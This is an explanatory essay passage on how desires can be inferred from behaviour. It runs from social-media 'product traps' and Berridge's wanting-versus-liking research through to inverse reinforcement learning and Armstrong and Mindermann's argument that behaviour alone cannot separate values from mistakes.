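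Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, thinks such a choice can still be rational. As Brown reports, he would let her consult the experience of people who resemble her to help estimate the 9, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give it relative to the 4. Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of the scores of her present and future selves, but her past behaviour can't supply the weights.

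### A shared wish to quit

People may also want something that none of them can get alone but that they could have together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested for such a wish in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, varied who else would give it up, and told the students that their answers could decide what happened and how much money they received. The averages for users of each app were as follows.

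| Who quits for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | must be paid $55 | must be paid $47 |
| The student, after the researchers have asked all other participants at her university to quit | must be paid $39 | must be paid $37 |
| Every participant at her university, including her | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Let u(1) be how well off a TikTok user is while the others use it too, and u(0) how well off she would be if she alone stopped. Set her situation with nobody on TikTok at zero. The first row of the table gives the difference between u(1) and u(0), and the last row gives u(1) itself:

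u(1) − u(0) = 55

u(1) = −24

so u(0) = −24 − 55 = −79

A student with these values makes no mistake by using TikTok, because −24 is better than −79. An observer who sees only that she refuses to quit for less than $55 will conclude that TikTok makes her life better, but she would be happier if it disappeared. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap and point out that it can catch people with perfect foresight and self-control.

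The middle row suggests that many students would break an agreement to quit together, since they still wanted $39 to stay off TikTok when others had been asked to leave. About 70% of users of each app wanted some payment in that situation. This makes the trap a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by using the app whatever the others do, though many would prefer that nobody used it. A shared wish like this might never appear in anyone's individual choices, even if everyone knew that everyone else had it.

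The dollar amounts are less reliable than the direction of the answers. Sunstein (2026) reports in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* that Facebook users would typically pay $5 a month to use the site but demand $99 to give it up, so the form of the question may have inflated the $55. The form matters less for the students' first choice in the last situation, which was whether everyone or nobody should quit, with no money involved. In that choice, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users wanted everyone to quit. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked the same questions about map apps, the average user wanted to be paid to lose them even if everyone else lost them too, so the wording alone doesn't make people want to abolish a product.

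The share of users who are trapped is less certain. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would rather live in a world without the app, well below 60%, while 57% of Instagram users said so, above 46%. The 60% and 46% figures concern four weeks without the app on one campus, not a world without it, but that difference doesn't obviously explain why the share is lower for TikTok and higher for Instagram. Among those who preferred a world without Instagram, 76% said they still used it partly for fear of missing out. Yet about a third said they wouldn't much mind being the only one to leave.

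Nobody carried out the mass shutdown either. It depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, and students in the Instagram version thought, on average, that the recruitment had a 45% chance of succeeding. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who refuse to quit an app for money may well like it more. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, add that older users and children may feel differently from students. The experiment shows that many people use an app every day and would like it gone, but it doesn't measure how common they are outside the sample.

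### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued for more than thirty years that the brain produces pursuit and enjoyment separately. If he is right, we can't always assume that people pursue what they enjoy, or at least what spares them something worse, as we still could with the students whose choices hid a wish. He puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks because he means processes that can operate without conscious feeling. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Berridge also distinguishes "wanting" from ordinary desire for something a person believes is good. "Wanting" is a pull towards a reward, usually triggered by something associated with it, such as the smell of coffee or the sight of a syringe.

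The first evidence came from rats' facial expressions. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the brain areas that drive the pursuit of rewards. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they licked their lips as usual when experimenters put sugar solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food without seeming to like it more.

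In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) used laser light to activate cells in rats' amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, whenever the rats encountered a rod that gave them painful shocks. The rats kept going back to the rod. *Wanting what hurts*, a follow-up from 2025, describes the same attraction in rats that would not work for the laser by itself, which suggests that they were not putting up with the shocks just because the laser felt good.

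Evidence from humans supports this. People with Parkinson's disease have too little dopamine and are often apathetic, yet Robinson and Berridge report that they rate the taste of milkshakes as highly as other people do. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally often. But they pressed the cocaine button more, showing a preference that they neither felt nor believed they had.

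Some researchers doubt that dopamine has so little to do with enjoyment. Rats lick a sugar solution in bursts, which get shorter when the solution is weaker. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024) points out that drugs that block dopamine also shorten the bursts, as if the sugar had become less pleasant. This disagreement is hard to settle because lip-licking and licking bursts are both indirect measures of enjoyment. But the argument here requires only that pursuit can continue without enjoyment, and the evidence from the shock rod and the cocaine buttons supports that whether or not dopamine affects how pleasant sugar tastes.

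Berridge's distinction offers a plausible explanation for Frankfurt's unwilling addict. In some people, repeated drug use makes the "wanting" system more sensitive to the drug, so the pull gets stronger even when the pleasure fades and the person sincerely wants to quit. An observer who looked only at the addict's choices would miss his desire to quit. An observer may also make the opposite mistake, concluding that an apathetic patient wouldn't enjoy a milkshake because he never fetches one.

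Sunstein describes an earlier experiment by Hunt Allcott and others in which people who were paid to leave Facebook for four weeks became slightly happier and less anxious, yet typically asked for about $86 to stay away for another four. This might be another case of "wanting" without much "liking". But the people who left also knew less about politics, and they may have missed their friends. Someone can reasonably accept being a little less happy for the sake of these things.

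### Hidden and copied desires

Sigmund Freud claimed that people push some wishes out of consciousness because they can't bear to have them, and that these wishes come back in disguise, as dreams, slips of the tongue or symptoms. In the 1890s, he treated a young woman he called Elisabeth von R. for pains in her legs. He concluded that she was in love with her brother-in-law and had briefly thought, at her sister's deathbed, that he was now free to marry her. She protested when Freud told her this, and he took the strength of her protest as a sign that he was right.

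Later research supports Freud's view that people can have desires they are unaware of. The cocaine users had a preference they were unaware of, and Berridge describes an experiment in which thirsty people poured and drank more after seeing happy faces too briefly to notice them, though their reported mood did not change. (Freud, as Berridge points out, thought that emotions could never be unconscious.) But these findings concern simple pulls towards drugs and drinks, and don't show that the mind hides a particular, shameful wish and expresses it as a pain in the leg. Some psychoanalysts have tried to connect this kind of research to psychoanalytic theory. *On the physiology of jouissance*, for example, uses Robinson and Berridge's theory to interpret the psychoanalytic idea of an enjoyment that people pursue compulsively. This may give the idea a biological basis, but an analyst can't use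 it to work out what a particular patient secretly wants.

The French critic René Girard thought that people rarely know what to want until they see someone else wanting it. In *Deceit, Desire, and the Novel* (1961), he argued that Don Quixote wants adventures because the knights in his books had them, and that many characters in great novels copy their desires from a rival they admire and resent. He also thought that Dostoevsky's underground man wants to be at his old schoolmates' dinner because they don't want him there.

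Girard applied the theory too widely, to almost every desire beyond basic appetites. A man who joins a queue outside a restaurant may have copied other people's wish to eat there, or he may have reasoned that so many people wouldn't wait for bad food. Still, copied desire would explain some collective traps. When Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed Americans about luxury brands, 44% of those who owned one said they would prefer a world without it. If these owners bought a handbag because other people wanted it, they might lose interest once those people did.

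### Evidence for a longing

One objection is that if an observer can ascribe desires that people's choices don't show, he can ascribe anything to anyone. A father who wanted his daughter to be a lawyer can say that she secretly longs for the law and dismiss her twenty happy years as a painter as sour grapes. Elisabeth von R. later told her own daughter that Freud had tried to persuade her that she loved her brother-in-law, but that it wasn't really so. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can use the claim to ignore what people say. Gul and Pesendorfer's rule of sticking to choices has the advantage of keeping economists from inventing wishes for other people.

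Freud addressed this objection in a late essay. He agreed that a patient's "no" proves little, but said the same of a "yes", and looked instead for new memories that fitted the interpretation. This standard is better than the one he applied to Elisabeth, though an analyst's suggestions can produce memories as well as uncover them. An observer who claims that someone has a longing should at least use the claim to predict something that might not happen, and say in advance what would count against it.

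The best test of a longing is often to offer people what they supposedly want. Bursztyn and colleagues did this, at least on paper, when they let students choose to have everyone quit. Elster's test for adaptation is similar, since someone who gave up a desire as hopeless should recover it when there is hope. But an offer can create a desire. Nobody in 1950 longed for a smartphone, even though people later bought them. And a refusal doesn't prove that there was no longing. A woman who has been told all her life that doctors are not for people like her may turn down a free appointment because she doesn't trust it.

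It may be enough to make the thing easier to do. If the lawyer's firm gives her Fridays off on full pay and she spends them painting, this supports her story. If she spends them catching up on contracts, she may have wanted to paint less than she wanted to be the sort of person who paints. Free Fridays don't remove every deterrent, though, since her parents might still be disappointed. And if she does paint, that shows only that she likes to do it one day a week, not that she wants to give up the law.

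Testimony is easier to get than other evidence, but also easier to fake. The lawyer may tell people at parties that she longs to paint because it makes her sound interesting. She may also be sincere but wrong, like the people who explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. The widows near Calcutta didn't complain, and the cocaine users denied a preference that their actions showed. As Brown points out, Sen still thought that economists needed introspection and discussion as well as choices. He must be right about some longings, because the lawyer can say that she wishes she wanted something else, but an observer couldn't learn this from anything she does at her desk.

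People also reveal what they want through what they regret and whom they envy. A man who insists that he never wanted a promotion, but is miserable for a week when a colleague gets it, probably did want it. But if Girard is right, the colleague's success may have caused the desire, and he may not have wanted the promotion before she got it. He may also envy her salary or larger office without wanting to do her job. Regret is better evidence of what a person wants now than of what she wanted when she made the choice. In Paul's example, the woman will be glad of her choice whether or not she has a child, so her lack of regret can't show that she chose what she had wanted.

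These tests go wrong for different reasons, so they are more convincing together. Suppose the lawyer tells a close friend, and not just people at parties, that she wants to paint. She also envies painters who are poor and unknown, and she spends her free Fridays painting. It would then be perverse to insist that she prefers the law because she goes to the office on Mondays. If she does none of the three, an observer should stop saying that she longs to paint, even if the story seems to fit her.

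The music student's case is harder to test because she wants to become someone with different tastes. If she ends up loving symphonies, the class may have produced a taste that has little to do with what she hoped for when she enrolled. If she drops out, she may still have wanted to change but found it too difficult.

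## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

An observer who concludes that the lawyer longs to paint draws on a lifetime of dealing with people. Computer scientists have tried to get machines to reach such conclusions from behaviour alone. Their main method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers an agent's reward function from its actions. A reward function is machine learning's counterpart to a utility function.

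### Reinforcement learning in reverse

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine learns by trial and error to score highly. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. But nobody knows how to write down a reward function for scrambling an egg. In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed inferring the reward function from behaviour instead. The machine watches someone who can already do the task and looks for a reward function that would make her behaviour optimal. It can then pursue the same reward in a kitchen it has never seen, where copying her movements would be useless.

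Economists independently developed very similar mathematics (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). One team used it to study Denmark's tax on new cars, long among the highest in the world. The tax had hardly varied, so there was no record of how Danes behaved under a lower one. The team inferred what car owners wanted, calculated what they would do under other taxes, and concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of was to infer travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of routes by 16 to 24%.

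Both methods assume that people's choices maximise their expected reward, apart from variation that looks random to an observer. If Danes systematically misjudge what a car will do for them, the prediction of what they will buy may still be right, but the claim that they will be better off may be wrong.

Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits many reward functions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the harmless ambiguities from the serious ones. One harmless ambiguity is that the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A serious one is that someone who gets the same reward from everything could behave in any way, so no observation can rule out that she cares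 about nothing.

A more serious ambiguity arises when the observer has seen too few environments. Suppose a woman drives to work along the coast, which is both faster and prettier than the motorway. She may care about speed or about scenery. If she still takes the coast road when roadworks make it slower, she must care about something besides speed. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the environments freely can recover the reward function from a small number of such experiments, but cannot determine its units or rule out that she cares about nothing.

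Their proof assumes that she does what is best by her own reward function in every environment. If she takes the coast road out of habit, the roadworks may show only how strong the habit is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies another case where this assumption fails, in which a person is still finding out what she likes while a machine tries to learn it from her choices.

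### One smoker, four explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann examine what an observer can infer when he doesn't know how rational a person is. They describe the person with three objects. Her policy, π, is the full rule for what she does in each situation. Her reward function, R, gives a score to each action in each situation. Her planner, p, is the process that turns the reward function into a policy, including whatever biases and weaknesses she has. So

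p(R) = π

The observer sees a person's policy π and wants to know her reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume he knows the entire policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. He can already predict everything she will do, so watching her for longer won't teach him anything.

A man vows every morning to stop smoking and smokes every evening. In this simplified case, he has only two choices a day. In the morning he can vow or keep quiet, and in the evening he can smoke or abstain. The following explanations of his behaviour each include a score for every action and a description of how he chooses.

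| Explanation | Vow | Keep quiet | Smoke | Abstain | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes smoking, rational | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score |
| Wants to quit, weak-willed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher score in the morning, smokes in the evening whatever the scores |
| Wants nothing, runs on habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Vows and smokes whatever the scores |
| Opposite reward, perverse | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower score |

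All four explanations predict that he will vow in the morning and smoke in the evening. Most people would pick the one in which he is weak-willed. The one in which he is rational has to assume that he likes making vows, perhaps because they please his wife, but that taste is not strange enough to rule the explanation out.

The other three rows are small versions of explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann construct for any policy. They call these pairs of planner and reward degenerate. The habit row uses an indifferent planner, which outputs the policy π whatever the reward function is. The row pairs this planner with a reward of zero, but any other reward function would fit equally well. So for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function.

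For the rational row, let Rπ be a reward function that gives 1 to the action the policy takes and 0 to every other action. A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, will reproduce the policy exactly. This is the machine-learning version of the thin reading of utility, in which a person counts as wanting whatever she does.

The perverse row comes from reversing both parts. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as if it were its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

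−p(−R) = p(R) = π

because the two minus signs cancel. Applied to the greedy planner, this gives a man who hates vowing and smoking and always does what he hates most. The same step works on any other explanation. Applied to the weak-willed smoker, it produces a man who would rather smoke than abstain and rather keep quiet than vow, with a planner that gets his mornings wrong.

Observing the man in more situations doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a friend offers one morning to lock up his cigarettes, and he accepts. The weak-willed explanation accounts for this easily. The rational explanation works only if he also gets a point for having his cigarettes locked up, which sounds contrived but is consistent with his behaviour. Allcott and colleagues inferred a self-control problem when people gave up money to keep limits on their phones, but a taste for having limits would also explain that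 choice.

Armstrong (2021) gives a similar example in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*. A man bidding for chocolate offers more after hearing a high, unrelated number. Psychologists call this anchoring and regard it as a bias, but he might enjoy naming prices close to numbers he has just heard. An experimenter could test this by letting him choose the number. If he enjoys matching it, he should pick a low one so that he can bid less, whereas if he thinks it is irrelevant, he might pick at random. But even if he picks at random, someone could defend the enjoyment explanation by adding that he also likes picking at random. Armstrong points out that we reject this only because we already assume a lot about people, for instance that they want money and see no value in matching an arbitrary number.

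### What a wrong guess could cost

Suppose a machine has to decide each evening whether to bring the smoker his cigarettes or hide them. It scores 1 if it does what he really wants and 0 if it doesn't. Its regret is the difference between the best score it could have had and the score it expects. If it brings the cigarettes with probability q, its regret is

1 − q if he wants to smoke

q if he wants to quit

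These add up to 1, so for any q, one of them is at least ½. A machine that always brings the cigarettes risks a regret of 1, the worst possible. Tossing a coin limits the regret to ½, and no other rule does better in the worst case.

Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which proved it for machines that receive false reward signals. One example is a household robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers the maximum reward. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot's observations fit both a shower that really is that rewarding and a broken sensor. For every reward function that fits its observations, a mirror image also fits, with high scores where the original has low ones. Whatever the robot does, its regrets under the two functions add up to the gap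 between the best and worst it could do, so at least one regret must be half that gap or more.

This result concerns the worst case among all possible reward functions, so it doesn't show that a machine is likely to do badly. A machine that was 99% sure the smoker wanted to quit could hide his cigarettes and expect to be right, but it would need a reason to be so sure. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) saw little new in this result, because Everitt and colleagues had already proved it, and thought the main contribution was the argument that simplicity doesn't help.

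### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists also have data that fit more than one explanation. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and scientists usually choose a simple one. We might expect this preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, to rule out the explanation that a man hates everything he does.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits need a program about as long as the list. Their argument about the degenerate pairs has two steps. Any pair that fits the policy can also generate it, because a short extra program applies the planner to the reward function. So for some small constant c,

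K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

Conversely, a short extra program can turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, it only has to say "do what the policy does" and add a reward of zero:

K(indifferent planner, 0) ≤ K(π) + c

Together, these inequalities mean that a degenerate pair is at most 2c longer than the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for programming languages that can express such basic operations briefly. They need this condition because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of human behaviour was a single symbol.

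They also prove, under the same condition, that reversing both the planner and the reward function hardly changes the complexity. A program that picks the lowest score needn't be longer than one that picks the highest. So simplicity gives us almost no reason to think the smoker wants to quit rather than keep smoking.

The remaining claim, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, is only a conjecture. If it is true, applying Occam's razor will select a degenerate pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible pair must specify how large each bias is in every situation, for example, that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It must also include answers to questions on which people disagree. When Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais choices, the respondents disagreed about which answer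 was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values without finding one.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't penalise the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy. Keeping only the reward function simple doesn't help, because a reward of zero is as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures, such as a model of a smoker who acts out of habit in the morning and likes everything he does in the evening. Rohin Shah, who introduced Armstrong's informal version of the argument, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It suggests, but doesn't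 prove, that the methods machine-learning engineers use to favour simple models would fail too.

### The comparison with physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for forecasting AI progress, objected that if this argument defeats Occam's razor when we look for values, it should also defeat it when we look for the laws of physics, which few philosophers of science would accept. Physicists explain the history of the universe as the result of laws applied to initial conditions. They could instead start with a void and a single law under which all of history simply happens, or put all of history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, these alternatives are at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation.

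He also found a gap in the case for the conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to think that the sensible pair is complex, but they need to show that it is more complex than the simplest description of the behaviour, which is also complex. The shortest program that reproduces everything the smoker does may compute what he wants and then how his cravings interfere. The indifferent planner would then have to contain this program plus a few extra symbols, so the sensible pair would be simpler.

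A few extra symbols can matter a good deal, because the usual way of turning complexity into probability halves an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit. An explanation that is 10 bits simpler than another starts out about a thousand times more probable. So showing that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible is not enough to show that Occam's razor would favour them.

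Armstrong replied that physicists mainly want to predict what happens, and the equivalent for human beings is predicting the policy, which Occam's razor can help with. Splitting the policy into values and mistakes is a further step. Kokotajlo answered that physicists need to split things up too, because they want to know what would have happened in other circumstances. If the only law is that history happens, then publishing the nuclear launch codes would have made no difference. This is a fair point about physics, but it doesn't carry over completely, because the smoker's full policy already covers what he would do in every circumstance, and the machine still can't work out from it whether to bring the cigarettes.

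Armstrong also defended the conjecture by comparing explanations to compressed files. A file that unpacks into a picture and a second, complicated one must be larger than a file that unpacks into the first picture alone, unless the second can easily be worked out from the first. Similarly, the sensible pair contains the policy and a detailed account of how far each choice falls short of the best one, while in the degenerate pairs this account is trivial. Kokotajlo thought that this assumed what Armstrong had to prove, because if the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate the behaviour, the account of mistakes adds no length. Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to derive the mistakes from the policy, but took the failure to find one as evidence that none exists.

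They did not agree, and the conjecture remains open. But Kokotajlo had said from the start that he suspected Occam's razor was not enough. He expected the simplest account of a human mind to have many parts that do not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to debate which parts a machine should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

A physicist can ignore a pair of minus signs that cancel, since both versions of the theory give the same results. In the reversed pair, however, the sign of the reward function decides whether a machine built to help the smoker brings the cigarettes or hides them.

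### Perfect prediction and better decisions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion without a theorem about complexity. He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine has to find a reasonable approximation to what this person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem", because real machines have much less data and computing power, and he says that even this easy version is far from solved.

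A table of what an expert would do in each situation is enough for a machine to perform as well as the expert, and a more accurate table makes it a better imitator. But the same method, applied to a smoker who vows to quit in the morning and smokes in the evening, produces a machine that does the same. To do better than the people it learns from, a machine has to distinguish which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to discard. A model of their mistakes lets it do this, which is why Christiano writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair."

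Engineers normally improve a model by comparing its predictions with the data, but that can't test such a model, because all four explanations of the smoker predict the data perfectly. Christiano doubts that we could find the right one by asking what the brain is designed to achieve, since the most likely answer is reproductive success, which isn't the goal most people want a machine to help them pursue.

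He thinks IRL can still work in narrow domains, where people behave fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Driving is such a case, but designing a city is not. The success with Google Maps fits this view. Drivers usually notice a wrong turn within minutes, while residents of a badly designed city may disagree for decades about whether its design was a mistake.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that a system that learns from behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. For example, a system that interpreted a smoker's habit as a rational choice would make sure that he never ran out of cigarettes.

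### Looking inside the head

Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so brain data might help to separate values from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside does help. Alice is playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing, because his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand. If Alice is a computer program, we can read the code and see whether it uses the cards or Bob's behaviour to estimate her chances.

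This works only if the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean, and a brain has no labels. A scan might show that the smoker's evening cigarette triggers a strong pull and very little pleasure, the kind of separation Berridge found between "wanting" and "liking". This would make the weak-willed explanation more plausible. But to conclude that the cigarette is a mistake, we must also assume that pleasure, or what he thinks in the morning, matters more than the pull.

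Armstrong's informal version of the argument includes a simple agent whose workings we know completely. It presses one button repeatedly until an outsider flips a switch, and then it presses a different button. The switch may have forced the agent to act against its wishes, freed it to do what it always wanted, or changed what it enjoys. The agent's program fits all three descriptions equally well. A human brain has far more structure, and brain data could rule out many planners that don't match how it works, but nothing in that structure marks which parts are values and which are errors.

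### Reading minds

People separate values from mistakes all the time, and often agree on the result. Most of us would say that the smoker wants to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and ask how it is possible, since their results apply to people as much as to machines. They conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they did not get from observation.

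A machine might acquire these assumptions from us. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic version of this idea. In the optimistic version, people label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", and the machine generalises from them. It can then learn from psychology papers and novels, because it can interpret what they say about preferences and mistakes. In the pessimistic version, values and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them, so the machine goes wrong as soon as it moves beyond those examples. For instance, anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and some moral judgements about purity seem to reuse the emotion of disgust.

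Armstrong sees a circular problem in the pessimistic case, because people write for readers who already know how to interpret other people. To a machine without this knowledge, a book about human motives is only more human behaviour, and it could treat every sentence the way we treat a dishonest politician's speech. The smoker's statement that he longs to stop is also only more behaviour, since an explanation that treats him as rational can assume that he is rewarded for saying so.

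Chatbots trained on human writing can now make such judgements, and would probably say that the smoker wants to quit. This supports the optimistic version, at least for familiar cases, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because predicting what people would say about the smoker is still predicting behaviour. Engineers who let that verdict decide what the machine does are assuming that people are right about him. Researchers still treat the problem as real. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) starts from the premise that behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward function, and other methods also add assumptions before they learn.

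Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions because they include judgements about what counts as acting reasonably. They compare their result to David Hume's claim that a description of how things are cannot by itself establish how they ought to be. Even "people usually try to get what they want" is a normative assumption. To check it, an observer would have to know what people want independently of what they do, and finding that out would require another assumption of the same kind.

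Armstrong also writes, more provocatively, that humans have no values unless we make strong assumptions about their rationality. The proofs show only that an observer can't work out the smoker's values from his policy alone. There could still be a fact about what he wants, and if there is, a normative assumption can be wrong. For example, a machine that gives his morning vows more weight than his evening cigarettes will conclude that he wants to quit, even if he makes the vows only to please his wife.

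## Learning values from people who choose badly

Engineers who want a machine to learn what people value have to make some normative assumption, because behaviour alone doesn't separate values from mistakes. They usually assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make mistakes at random. This assumption implies that a man who smokes every evening wants to smoke. Researchers have tried to improve on it by using what psychologists know about human error, but their results depend heavily on what they assume about the mistakes.

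### Boltzmann rationality

The usual assumption goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality, because its formula resembles one that the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann used for the energies of molecules. A person picks option x with probability

P(x) = e^(βR(x)) / Σ e^(βR(y))

where R is her reward function and the sum runs over all the options she has. The parameter β measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best option. When there are only two options, the formula depends only on the difference between their rewards:

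P(x rather than y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R(x) − R(y))))

When β is 1, she picks the better of two options about 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and about 95% of the time if it is better by 3.

This second formula is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots on people's choices between two replies. Engineers fit a reward model, which scores replies so that the formula predicts those choices as well as possible, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, has no separate reward model but keeps the same link between choices and rewards (Xing, 2026, *Attention Limited Reward Learning*). Engineers generally use one value of β for every person and every question.

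To see how much the formula assumes, suppose a man scrolls through his phone on 80% of evenings and reads a novel on the other 20%. Set β at 1 and let scrolling be worth 3. He scrolls four times as often as he reads, so the difference in reward must be the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4:

R(reading) = 3 − 1.4 = 1.6

Now suppose that he has a present bias. Scrolling is fun at once, but the benefits of reading come later, so he gives them only half their weight (b = 0.5). His choices then reveal the reduced value of reading, and the full value is twice as high:

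0.5 × R(reading) = 1.6, so R(reading) = 3.2

The record of his evenings is the same, but reading ranks above scrolling in the second model. A machine using the first model would find him more videos, while one using the second might hide his phone.

The ranking flips only if the present bias is strong enough, with b below about 0.54. The result also depends on setting the reward for scrolling at 3. That choice is arbitrary in the first model, because adding the same amount to both rewards changes no prediction. In the second model, though, present bias shrinks the whole later benefit, so it matters how far that benefit is from zero. If scrolling were worth only 2, the second model would put reading at about 1.2, and scrolling would still be ahead. An observer therefore needs to know how strong the man's bias is and how much he gets out of scrolling, and can't work out either from the 80%.

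### Diners who give in to donuts

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program designed to infer a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. Its input is the routes diners take through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, but she passes a donut shop just before she gets there and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids this donut shop, and she eats at the café.

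Alice and Beth both have a form of present bias called hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. A larger k means a stronger bias. Like the simpler version with b, it can make someone abandon a plan once a reward gets close. Alice is naive and doesn't expect the donuts to tempt her, while Beth is sophisticated and plans around the temptation.

The program compares many possible diners, with different tastes, beliefs about which shops are open, strengths of bias and amounts of random error. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed path, and gives more weight to those with a higher probability. Alice's path is strange for a donut lover, who would have stopped at the other branch, closer to where she started. So either she chooses very erratically or she is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than donuts,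 but not so much more that she could have resisted them. Her route therefore provides information that a list of where she ate would not.

Accounting for present bias can change the conclusion about what someone prefers. In one test, a diner chose donuts in two episodes and the café in the third, after a detour like Beth's. The program estimated a 59% probability that he preferred the café. A model without present bias would infer that he preferred donuts and treat the detour as random error.

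Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain the same walks. Those who had already seen Alice choose the café on other occasions thought temptation best explained her route. The others more often suggested that she had a false belief, such as thinking the nearer donut shop was closed, or that she simply liked one donut shop better than the other. The program's three most likely explanations matched theirs. Of 50 people, 54% thought the diner with two donut meals and one café meal preferred the café, which is close to an even split.

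The program can reach these conclusions because it considers only certain kinds of diner. Some give in to temptation, but none hates everything they pursue, although such a diner could take the same path. The program also assumes that the value a meal has before discounting is what the diner really wants. The comparison with human judges shows that people make similar assumptions when they judge choices about lunch, but it can't show that the assumptions are correct. Evans and colleagues named finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for later work.

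### Knowing the bias and getting it wrong

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people instead of using human judges. They wrote the simulated people's reward functions, so they could check their inferences against them, which isn't possible with real people because nobody has an independent record of their reward functions. They gave the simulated people biases such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and loss aversion, then tried to recover the rewards from behaviour.

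When the program was given an agent's exact bias, it often learned more about the agent's preferences than it could from a perfectly rational agent. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned far ahead merged between two other cars whether or not she cared much about speed. A short-sighted driver swung off the road to overtake if she cared a lot about speed, and merged normally if she cared less. There were four possible sets of preferences. Watching the far-sighted driver gave the program almost no information about which was right, while watching the most short-sighted driver was about as useful as ruling out two of them.

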